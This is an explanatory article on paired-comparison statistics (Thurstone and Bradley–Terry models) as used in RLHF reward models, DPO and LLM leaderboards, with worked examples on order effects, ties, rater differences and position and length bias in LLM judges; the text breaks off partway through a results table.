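# Paired-comparison models for human and AI preference data: order effects, ties, rater differences and cycles

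## The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models and how alignment uses them

A paired comparison is one judgement of which of two items is better. Paired-comparison models turn a collection of such judgements into a score for each item. An item scores higher if it wins more often, and the same number of wins counts for more against stronger opponents. Statisticians and psychologists first built these models for chess players and handwriting samples, and researchers have since applied them to wine tasting, animal behaviour and exam marking. Most recently, developers of large language models have become heavy users. They use comparisons to train language models to give the answers people prefer, which is a large part of alignment (getting an AI system to act as its users and developers intend), and to rank finished models on public leaderboards.

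The verdict comes from a rater, who may be a paid contractor, a member of the public or another language model (an "LLM judge"). Developers rely on these verdicts because a person who could not write a good answer can often pick the better of two. According to Nathan Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone in the field trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and scores them with the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model.

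### Thurstone's model

The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published the older of the two classic models in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the observation that people are inconsistent, so someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may choose differently. Thurstone supposed that the apparent excellence of each sample varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the rater picks whichever sample seems better at that moment.

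The models can measure the distance between two samples because raters are inconsistent. If a rater chose sample A over sample B every time, the choices would show only that A ranks higher, not by how much. If the rater chooses A 70% of the time, the gap is modest compared with the fluctuation in the rater's judgments.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the impressions of all items fluctuate independently, by the same amount and along a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Take that common amount, the standard deviation of one item's impressions, as the unit of measurement. Then

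$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores (the typical impressions) and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes in because the difference of two fluctuating impressions fluctuates more than either alone. To get a distance from data, run the formula backwards. A 70% win rate corresponds to $z = 0.524$, so the two items lie $1.414 \times 0.524 = 0.74$ units apart. Thurstone thought Case V good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that its equal-fluctuation assumption "should not be made without experimental test".

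### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out for chess in the late 1920s. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equals $s_i - s_j$. With a gap of 0, each item has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

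Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions also leads to the Bradley–Terry model if the noise has a different distribution. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains one way this can happen. Suppose many small stimuli make up an impression. If the impression is their average, its noise tends to a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If the impression is the largest of them, its noise typically tends to a Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

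It would be hard to tell from data which account is true, because the two curves nearly coincide once the units match. *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution* (Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2009) found that $\sigma(1.702z)$ differs from $\Phi(z)$ by at most 0.0095, so the two win probabilities are always within one percentage point of each other. The best conversion factor varies slightly along the curve. *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive* (Linacre, 1997) put it at about 1.6 near an even contest and 1.8 at a 96% win rate. The curves differ meaningfully only far out in the tails. At $z = 3$ the normal curve gives the weaker item a 0.13% chance of winning and the matched logistic curve gives it 0.6%, more than four times as much. Few datasets contain enough lopsided pairs to reveal this difference, and Hamilton and colleagues report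 that fits of the two models are "usually very similar". Convenience has mostly settled the choice, since only the logistic curve has a simple closed formula.

### Fitting three items

Suppose raters compare three items, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 6 times, and A beats C 8 times.

No set of three scores reproduces all three win rates exactly. Converting each win rate to log-odds gives a gap of 0.85 between A and B, 0.41 between B and C, and 1.39 between A and C, but the first two gaps add up to about 1.25, not 1.39. The fitted scores can therefore only approximate the win rates.

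Maximum likelihood is the usual compromise. For any candidate scores, the model assigns a probability to each of the 30 verdicts. Multiply these together (or, more conveniently, add their logarithms) and choose the scores that make the total as large as possible:

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, \log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. With all scores equal, the total is $-20.8$. It peaks at $-17.8$, with C at 0, B at 0.44 and A at 1.33.

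| Pair | Observed | Bradley–Terry fit | Thurstone fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 70.9% | 70.7% |
| B beats C | 60% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| A beats C | 80% | 79.1% | 79.3% |

At the maximum of the likelihood, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which gives a simple check on any such fit. For example, A won 15 comparisons, and the fitted probabilities give it $7.09 + 7.91 = 15$ expected wins. For a fixed schedule of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry scores therefore depend only on how many times each item won. This is convenient, but it means the scores omit any information in the pattern of who beat whom.

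A finite maximum-likelihood estimate does not always exist. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, raising its score would always improve the fit, so no finite score would be the best. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the exact condition for a finite estimate, which goes back to Ford in 1957: however the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten some item in the other. When this condition fails, analysts add a penalty or a prior distribution that pulls scores towards each other.

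### Why only differences count

Setting C's score to 0 in the example was arbitrary. The formula contains only $s_i - s_j$, so adding 5 to all three scores leaves every predicted win rate the same, and no number of comparisons can determine whether C's score is 0 or 5.

In statistical terms, the overall level of the scores is not identified. A parameter is identified if unlimited comparisons of the kind collected would determine its value. The differences between the scores of A, B and C are identified, and analysts fix the overall level by convention, either by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one reference item's score to zero. But if raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, the difference between A and C is also unidentified, because no comparison links the two pairs.

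### Reward models

The first use in alignment is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Each item in the comparison model is one response to one prompt.

That choice of item changes the estimation problem. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out, a typical dataset has about half as many comparisons as items, since each response appears in one comparison and never again. Fitting a free score to each would be hopeless. It would also be useless, because the whole purpose is to score responses that nobody has judged yet. So the score becomes a function $r_\theta(x, y)$ of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$,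 computed by a language model with a small extra layer on top, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Apart from the sign and the averaging, this is the log-likelihood of the three-item example. In Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) it takes up one line of code.

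The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of responses in it. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. The team prevented this by keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step.

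The identification problem is stronger here. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. When every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the data determine the differences in reward within each prompt but not how rewards compare across prompts, so a reward of 2 for a poem and 1 for a tax answer does not mean that raters liked the poem more.

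### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the usual RLHF objective. Find a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

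KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probabilities and reweights them by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Now solve for the reward instead:

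$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves nothing except the model in training and the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

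where $h_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ stands in for the reward. The bracket is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the response.

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, the implied reward gap is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that raters prefer the chosen response is then 62%, up from 50% at the start of training, when the gap was 0.

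In DPO, an item is still one response to one prompt, and its score is now $\beta$ times the log-ratio. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Any errors in that assumption directly affect the language model's weights.

### Leaderboards

On a leaderboard, each item compared is a whole language model. The most prominent leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which its developers described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. The operators fit the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. They use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for each score, redrawing the votes at random many times, refitting each time and recording how much the score changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes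 the convention of treating models as indistinguishable if their intervals overlap.

This is much closer to the sporting problem the Bradley–Terry model came from. Sun and colleagues cite 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate a separate score for each one. However, each score averages over whatever prompts visitors submit.

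| Use | One item | Where its score comes from | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A response to a prompt | A network that reads both | Usually one |
| DPO | A response to a prompt | Log-ratio of two models' probabilities | Usually one |
| Leaderboard | A whole model | A free number, fitted to votes | Thousands |

### Four assumptions

All three uses take over four assumptions from the formula $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, most of them by leaving something out.

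The formula has no term for which item the rater saw first, so it cannot account for order effects (called position bias when the rater is an LLM judge).

**The model allows only two outcomes.** The probabilities that $i$ wins and that $j$ wins add up to one, so a tie has no probability. Thurstone also restricted his law to experiments in which raters may not answer "equal". Arena offers a tie button, but the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models had no midpoint, so raters had to choose.

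**The models treat raters as interchangeable.** The formula has no term for who gave the verdict. Thurstone derived his law for a single observer and thought it safe to extend to a group only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". A simple agreement rate does not show whether a group is split. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which would happen if every rater had an 84% chance of choosing the same favoured answer on each pair, or if 84% of raters always chose one answer and 16% always chose the other.

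The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences lie on a single scale. The 130 Arena models form 8,385 pairs, each with its own win rate, and Bradley–Terry predicts all of these rates from 129 independent score differences. Under the model, odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. A weaker consequence is stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. No set of scores can fit preferences that form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

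Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state flatly that real preferences violate the model's assumptions, and Lambert takes much the same view in his lecture. They are surely right, but every statistical model is false somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how much each violation changes the scores.

### Noisy scores and wrong scores

A Bradley–Terry fit underestimates attentive raters' preferences when other raters vote at random. Suppose attentive raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, a gap of 1.39 in log-odds, but half of all votes come from people who click at random. The observed win rate is then 65%, and the fitted gap is about 0.62.

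The standard error of that gap falls from roughly 0.21 with 100 votes to 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate settles at less than half the true value. More votes cannot correct this error, because it comes from the model rather than the sample. The bootstrap cannot reveal it either, since each redrawn set of votes contains about the same share of random clicks. A narrow interval on a leaderboard therefore shows only that the sampling error is small.

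A better model could not recover the gap of 1.39 from these votes. A 65% win rate fits a small gap among raters who are all attentive exactly as well as a large gap when half the raters click at random, so the votes cannot identify either the gap among attentive raters or the share of random clickers. More votes of the same kind would not help. Both quantities would be identified if each vote were recorded with the rater's identity and raters voted many times.

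The harm done by errors in reward scores depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, which is true when a system generates several answers and keeps the best. An error that shrinks all gaps between scores by the same factor would then do no harm. In RLHF with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps also matters, because the solution above weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the model stays closer to its starting point than its developers intended. Errors that favour some items over others are worse, since they can change the order.

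To compare a richer model with the plain one, analysts mostly use held-out log loss. They fit each model on part of the data, use it to predict the probability of each outcome in the rest, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. The three-item fit gives A a 79% chance against C, so the loss would be 0.23 for a new win by A and 1.57 for a new win by C. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693. Holding data out matters because extra parameters never worsen a model's best fit to the data it was fitted on, whether or not they capture anything real.

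The choice of held-out data also matters. The InstructGPT team trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of its contractors. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from those contractors and 69.6% from the remaining fifth. The gap is small, but a random split of the comparisons would not have revealed it.

Even perfect scores leave some log loss because raters are inconsistent. On the votes that include random clickers, no model that sees only the two items can average below 0.647. The plain Bradley–Terry model, with its gap of 0.62, reaches that minimum even though it is badly wrong about what attentive raters think. Held-out log loss can expose a model that misdescribes the votes, but it cannot detect an error that the votes do not identify.

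## Position bias as a parameter

Analysts can estimate position bias from votes only if raters saw the answers in suitable orders. They do this by adding one parameter to the Bradley–Terry formula, which also removes the bias from the scores.

### Davidson and Beaver's model

The problem is older than language models. In a taste test, a sample may win simply because the taster tried it first. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, lists two early remedies: an analysis by Scheffé from 1952 that allowed for order, and a 1957 extension of Thurstone's model by Harris. Davidson and Beaver published the version for the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, set it out, the model multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant $\gamma$. With $b = \log \gamma$, this becomes

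$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \begin{cases} \sigma(s_i - s_j + b) & \text{if } i \text{ comes first} \\ \sigma(s_i - s_j - b) & \text{if } j \text{ comes first} \end{cases}$$

A positive $b$ helps the first item and a negative $b$ helps the second. Sports statisticians use the same term for home advantage.

Besides matching each item's number of wins, as before, the maximum-likelihood fit must now also match the total number of wins by first-shown items.

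LLM judges on a panel differ in which position they favour, so analysts give each judge $k$ its own constant $b_k$. When two answers are equally good, the first wins with probability $\sigma(b_k)$. The table also shows how $b_k$ affects an answer that is better by 1 in log-odds.

| $b$ | First answer wins an equal pair | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second |
|---|---|---|---|
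| 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 78% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 27% |

Once $b$ exceeds the quality gap, the worse answer usually wins if it comes first.

### Telling order from quality

Suppose a judge sees A before B, A before D, B before C and D before C, and never sees any of these pairs in the opposite order. If the four answers are equally good and the judge has an order effect of 1, the answer shown first wins 73% of the time in every pair. Scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and D, and 0 for C, with no order effect, predict the same four win rates. So do combinations of the two, such as an order effect of 0.4 with a quality gap of 0.6 in each pair. Collecting more votes in the same orders therefore would not identify the order effect $b$.

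Reversing the order of one pair distinguishes the two explanations. When the judge sees B before A, A should still win 73% of the time if only quality matters, but 27% if only order matters. In general, $b$ is half the difference between A's log-odds of winning in the two orders, and the quality gap is the average of the two log-odds.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove a general rule for when a judge's votes identify the order effect, $b$. The rule uses a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins every pair that the judge compared. Each closed loop in the graph has a count, which adds 1 for every step from the item shown first to the item shown second and subtracts 1 for every step in the other direction. If we add up the log-odds that each item beats the next one around a loop, the score differences cancel because the loop ends where it began, leaving $b$ times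 the count. When the comparisons connect all the items, the votes identify $b$ if and only if some loop has a nonzero count.

In the example, the steps of the walk from A to B to C to D and back to A count +1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. With the reversed pair, the walk from A to B and back to A has a total of +2.

In a loop with an odd number of comparisons, the order effects cannot fully cancel, so comparing three items in a triangle identifies $b$ even if raters see each pair in only one order. In the three-item example from the previous section, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C added up to slightly less than those for A over C. If raters always saw A before B and C, and B before C, the fitted order effect would be $0.85 + 0.41 - 1.39 = -0.13$, and the model would match all three win rates perfectly. But the mismatch could equally have come from chance, or from preferences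 that do not lie on one scale. Showing a pair in both orders gives an estimate of $b$ without assuming that scores add up across pairs.

A study can easily fail the test by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline and always showing the baseline second. These comparisons form no loops, and $b$ is added to every new model's lead over the baseline. The new models are still ranked correctly against each other, but any of them may appear to beat the baseline only because of position bias.

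Position bias is easier to isolate than many other biases. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) single out position as the exception among the bias terms they study, because display order can change while the two answers stay the same.

### Twenty-one judges, both orders

Cai and colleagues then collected data that easily pass the test. They took prompts with two answers and a human verdict from three public collections: 7,738 from Chatbot Arena, 1,199 from MT-Bench and 945 from PandaLM. They had 22 LLM judges compare each pair in both orders, and dropped one judge that declared a tie more than half the time. That left about 410,000 judgements from 18 open-weight models and three commercial ones. They excluded ties, which made up 7% to 11% of the judgements in each collection, and gave each judge its own scores and $b_k$.

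The fitted order effects varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the first answer while others favoured the second. Judges with larger effects tended to contradict themselves more often when the answers were swapped. The two measures can only roughly agree, because noise also produces contradictions. A judge that tosses a fair coin between two equal answers has no order effect, yet it will contradict itself on half of all swapped pairs. When there is an order effect, the contradictions favour one position.

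*OSCAR* (2026) shows that if every pair appears equally often in both orders, a model without $b$ still puts the better answer ahead but shrinks the gaps, which makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. Unbalanced orders distort the estimates more. To measure this distortion, Cai and colleagues took the five judges that contradicted themselves most, numbered the models, and kept every judgement in which the lower-numbered model came first but only 5% of the swapped copies. In such data, an order effect acts as a bonus or a penalty for low-numbered models.

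A Bradley–Terry fit that ignored order and pooled all the judges then predicted held-out human verdicts much worse. The predictions of DIAL, the team's own method, which includes $b_k$, stayed stable. The team next added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of content. Predictions from the fits without an order term got worse again, while DIAL's stayed stable.

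Real datasets contain this kind of imbalance. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) analysed MT-Bench votes in which claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while the reverse was true of llama-13b. Any preference for the second answer would have raised claude-v1's score and lowered llama-13b's.

### From judges' scores to human preferences

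Removing the order effect leaves the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. DIAL therefore has a second stage that uses a small number of human votes. It first extracts a shared set of scores, $\mu$, from all the judges. It then assumes that the human scores are a multiple of these, $s_H = c\mu$, and uses the human votes only to estimate $c$.

The calibrated fit needs far fewer human votes because it estimates only one number, whereas an ordinary fit to human votes estimates 19 score differences for the 20 Arena models in the study. Cai and colleagues show that, when the assumption holds, estimation error adds roughly $d/(2n)$ to the expected log loss, where $d$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of human votes. With 200 votes, the added loss is about 0.048 for the ordinary fit and 0.0025 for the calibrated one. On the Arena data, the ordinary fit needed 800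 human votes before it reliably had a finite solution. With far fewer votes, DIAL already produced a ranking that agreed well with held-out human votes.

The assumption is strong, however, because changing $c$ can stretch or reverse the judges' whole ranking but cannot swap two models and leave the others in order. For Arena's 828 non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the judges' overall consensus in every split of the data where the test could run. The test did not reject a consensus re-estimated from the judges' verdicts on non-English prompts alone. Apparently, the judges had captured what people wanted on those prompts, but pooling the languages had hidden this.

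A more flexible version of DIAL fits the human and LLM votes together, choosing the weight on the LLM votes that best predicts human votes left out of the fit. This helped when LLM votes were scarce or some judges were deliberately corrupted. With all 21 judges and plenty of votes, it did little better than the simple version.

### How large the effect is

Cai and colleagues plot their estimates of $b_k$ but don't list them. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates for three small commercial models that compared pairs of summaries in both orders. The position parameter $\beta$ was about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The formula adds $\beta$ to one answer's side and subtracts it from the other's. This shifts the log-odds by $2\beta$, so the values need doubling to match $b$.

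| Judge | $b = 2\beta$ | First answer wins an equal pair | Chose first both times | Chose second both times | $b$ from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 45% | 38 | 68 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 24% | 27 | 273 | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1% | 1 | 794 | −3.34 |

The last column is a rough check that needs no scores. Suppose A is better than B by $\Delta$. The odds that the judge picks the first answer are $e^{\Delta + b}$ when A comes first and $e^{-\Delta + b}$ when B does. The product of these odds is $e^{2b}$, so the judge is $e^{2b}$ times as likely to choose the first answer both times as to choose the second both times, however good the answers are. Half the logarithm of the ratio of the number of pairs where the judge chose the first answer both times to the number where it chose the second both times estimates $b$.

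For GPT-4o-mini, the two estimates are nearly equal. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the check depends on a single pair, so it shows little except that the effect is enormous. DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably leans slightly towards the second answer, since a split of 68 to 38 would be unusual for a judge with no preference. Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively unaffected by position because its interval includes zero.

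The team also suggests that combining judges lets their opposing order effects cancel, but these three judges all favour the same position, so a vote among them would keep the bias. Modelling the bias improves prediction. On the summary data with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, leaving out the position parameter raised held-out log loss from 9.78 to 9.90 per pair of summaries. This total covers the human labels as well as the judge's two verdicts.

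Katoch and colleagues found a much smaller average effect on MT-Bench, −0.165, which means the first answer would win 46% of comparisons between equally good answers. The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign may be a misprint, because an interval centred on the estimate would end at about −0.076. The effect also varied between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.337, about twice the size of the average.

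Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found strong position bias in every judge they tested, and these older judges usually favoured the first answer. The same judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so a test with placebo pairs (identical items presented as if they might differ) would have missed the bias.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The answer labelled A won the majority on 72% of the questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, and only the 72% differed significantly from an even split. Answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from GPT-4o, so the totals for A and B cannot separate a preference for the first answer, which is Yagubyan's interpretation, from the possibility, acknowledged in the paper,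 that GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers. The same problem arises when a baseline is always shown second.

### Is one number per judge enough?

GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in Zhang and colleagues' data and, if Yagubyan's reading is right, the first answer in the other study. The confound might explain the conflict, or the difference in tasks and prompts might. If the tasks and prompts explain it, GPT-4o-mini does not have a single order effect.

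Other evidence suggests that position bias depends on both the answers being compared and the instructions to the judge. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that it changes with the difference in quality between the answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that reasoned in writing before their verdict had more cases of extreme disagreement between the two orders than judges that answered directly, even where their average disagreement was smaller.

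A constant $b$ predicts some of this variation. With $b = 0.5$, an answer exactly as good as its rival wins 62% of the time when shown first and 38% when shown second, a swing of 24 percentage points. An answer better by 3 wins 97% and 92% of the time, a swing of 5 points. Judges should therefore contradict themselves more often on close pairs even if their order effect never changes. To show that a constant is too simple, a study would have to find that the shift in log-odds itself varies, which counts of reversed verdicts do not establish.

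In a simulation, Cai and colleagues gave each combination of judge and pair its own order effect, with a standard deviation of up to 1 around the judge's average, but still fitted a single constant per judge. The typical error in the estimated averages grew from 0.04 to 0.11. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well the fitted ranking matches the true human one (1 is a perfect match), fell from 0.98 to 0.93. DIAL still did better than the same method without an order term, and better than a fit to the 800 human votes alone, which had a $\tau$ of 0.89.

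This was a fairly easy test, because the scatter was unrelated to which answers were better. A judge might instead favour the first answer only when it comes from a particular model. If that model also appears first more often than the others, a single constant will correct its score by the wrong amount.

Butler and Whelan describe a model that gives each item two strengths, one for when it comes first and one for when it comes second. For 20 language models, that means 39 free parameters, compared with 20 for a model with a single order effect. They remark that a single order effect often fits the data, though perhaps only because there are too few data to show otherwise. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) lets the order effect depend on how strong the items are. Analysts can compare such models with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether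 the extra parameters raise the likelihood by more than chance would. LLM judgements are cheap enough that a lack of data is a poor reason to skip the test.

Showing every pair in both orders avoids most of the difficulty, but it requires running the judge twice on each pair. A pair's order effect enters the two log-odds with opposite signs, so averaging them cancels it, even if the effect differs from pair to pair. With a constant $b_k$, the analyst can swap only some of the pairs, assuming that the order effect is the same for the rest.

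### Human raters

Reviews of LLM judges often note that people show position bias too. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) says so in general terms, and *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) cites two studies of human choice, Blunch (1984) and Raghubir and Valenzuela (2006). Neither study examined people comparing two AI-written texts.

The new models for LLM judges mostly assume that human raters have no position bias. DIAL has no order term for its human votes, and neither does BayesJudge, which instead gives each human rater a table of error rates.

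Cai and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of the order effect. In their Arena sample, voters chose answer A 2,771 times and answer B 2,659 times. If A and B are the sides on which voters saw the answers, and the site assigned models to sides at random, the answers on each side should be equally good on average. The counts then imply an order effect of about 0.04, with a standard error of 0.03. An effect of that size means the first answer wins 51% of equal pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Voters who lean in opposite directions could still produce an average near zero, and the result is weak evidence about paid raters who read hundreds of long answers in a row. Developers who record which answer each rater saw first could estimate the effect in their own data by adding one parameter to the model.

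## Length, format and model family: biases that comparisons alone cannot separate from quality

LLM judges and people often prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers. Analysts usually correct for length as they do for position bias, by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, estimating its coefficient along with the scores, and treating the adjusted scores as quality. This works for position because the same two answers can appear in either order. But each answer has only one length, so if the model gives every answer its own score, analysts cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality.

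### Why the votes cannot determine the length bias

Let $x_i$ be the length of answer $i$, or any other fixed feature, such as whether it uses bullet points. With $i$ shown first, the extended model is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(s_i - s_j + c\,(x_i - x_j) + b\big)$$

where $s_i$ is now meant to be quality alone, $c$ is the judge's bias per unit of length and $b$ is the order effect. Xu and colleagues prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that no set of comparisons can determine $c$. Pick any number $\delta$, raise every quality score by $\delta x_i$ and lower $c$ by $\delta$. The log-odds become

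$$(s_i + \delta x_i) - (s_j + \delta x_j) + (c - \delta)(x_i - x_j) + b = s_i - s_j + c\,(x_i - x_j) + b$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same, no matter which pairs the judge saw or how often. The votes identify $b$ and differences in the apparent score $s_i + c x_i$, but not how much of that score is quality.

The columns show quality scores for four example answers, two long ($x = 1$) and two short ($x = 0$), under three values of $c$.

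| Answer | Length | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| B | Short | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | Long | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | Short | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three columns predict exactly the same votes. For example, if there is no order effect, A beats B 60% of the time in each. But the best answer is A in the first column and B in the other two, and the worst is D or C depending on the column.

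Xu and colleagues say that this would not surprise any psychometrician, but they object that developers report "debiased" scores as if the data had determined them. To show on real verdicts that the data do not determine $c$, they took 48 pools of answers, fixed $c$ at a range of values, refitted everything else each time and recorded the change in log-likelihood. The change was zero to four decimal places in every pool. The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the extra data made no difference, as the algebra guarantees.

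Reward models have the same problem. A network that reads the whole response can work out its length, so its score can include any length effect that developers try to capture in a separate term. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) mentions attempts to train reward models whose scores are uncorrelated with length. This gives a definite separation of length bias from quality, but only by assuming that length and quality are unrelated.

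### How the prior chooses

Software still returns a single value of $c$, because analysts add prior distributions that pull the scores and $c$ towards zero. Once there are enough comparisons to pin down the apparent scores $\phi_i$, the most probable value is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior pulls the quality scores together, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the prior on $c$. Without the $1/\tau^2$, this is the slope from an ordinary regression of apparent score on length.

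In the four-answer example, the $c = 0$ column gives the apparent scores. The long answers average 1.5 and the short ones 1.0, so the slope is 0.5. With Xu and colleagues' settings, $\lambda = 1$ and $1/\tau^2 = 0.1$, the estimated length bias is 0.45. The fit therefore attributes nearly all of the difference between long and short answers to bias, which is correct only if long and short answers are about equally good. Learning $\tau$ from the data changes the strength of this assumption but does not test it.

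### Where the correction helps and where it hurts

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on data designed to satisfy the assumption. They built pools of 30 short overviews of the Moon, each made of six true or false statements, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In half the overviews, they followed each statement with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. They then measured how many of the five best overviews each method found (top-$k$ recall, with $k = 5$).

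| Judge | Pools | Recall, plain fit | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
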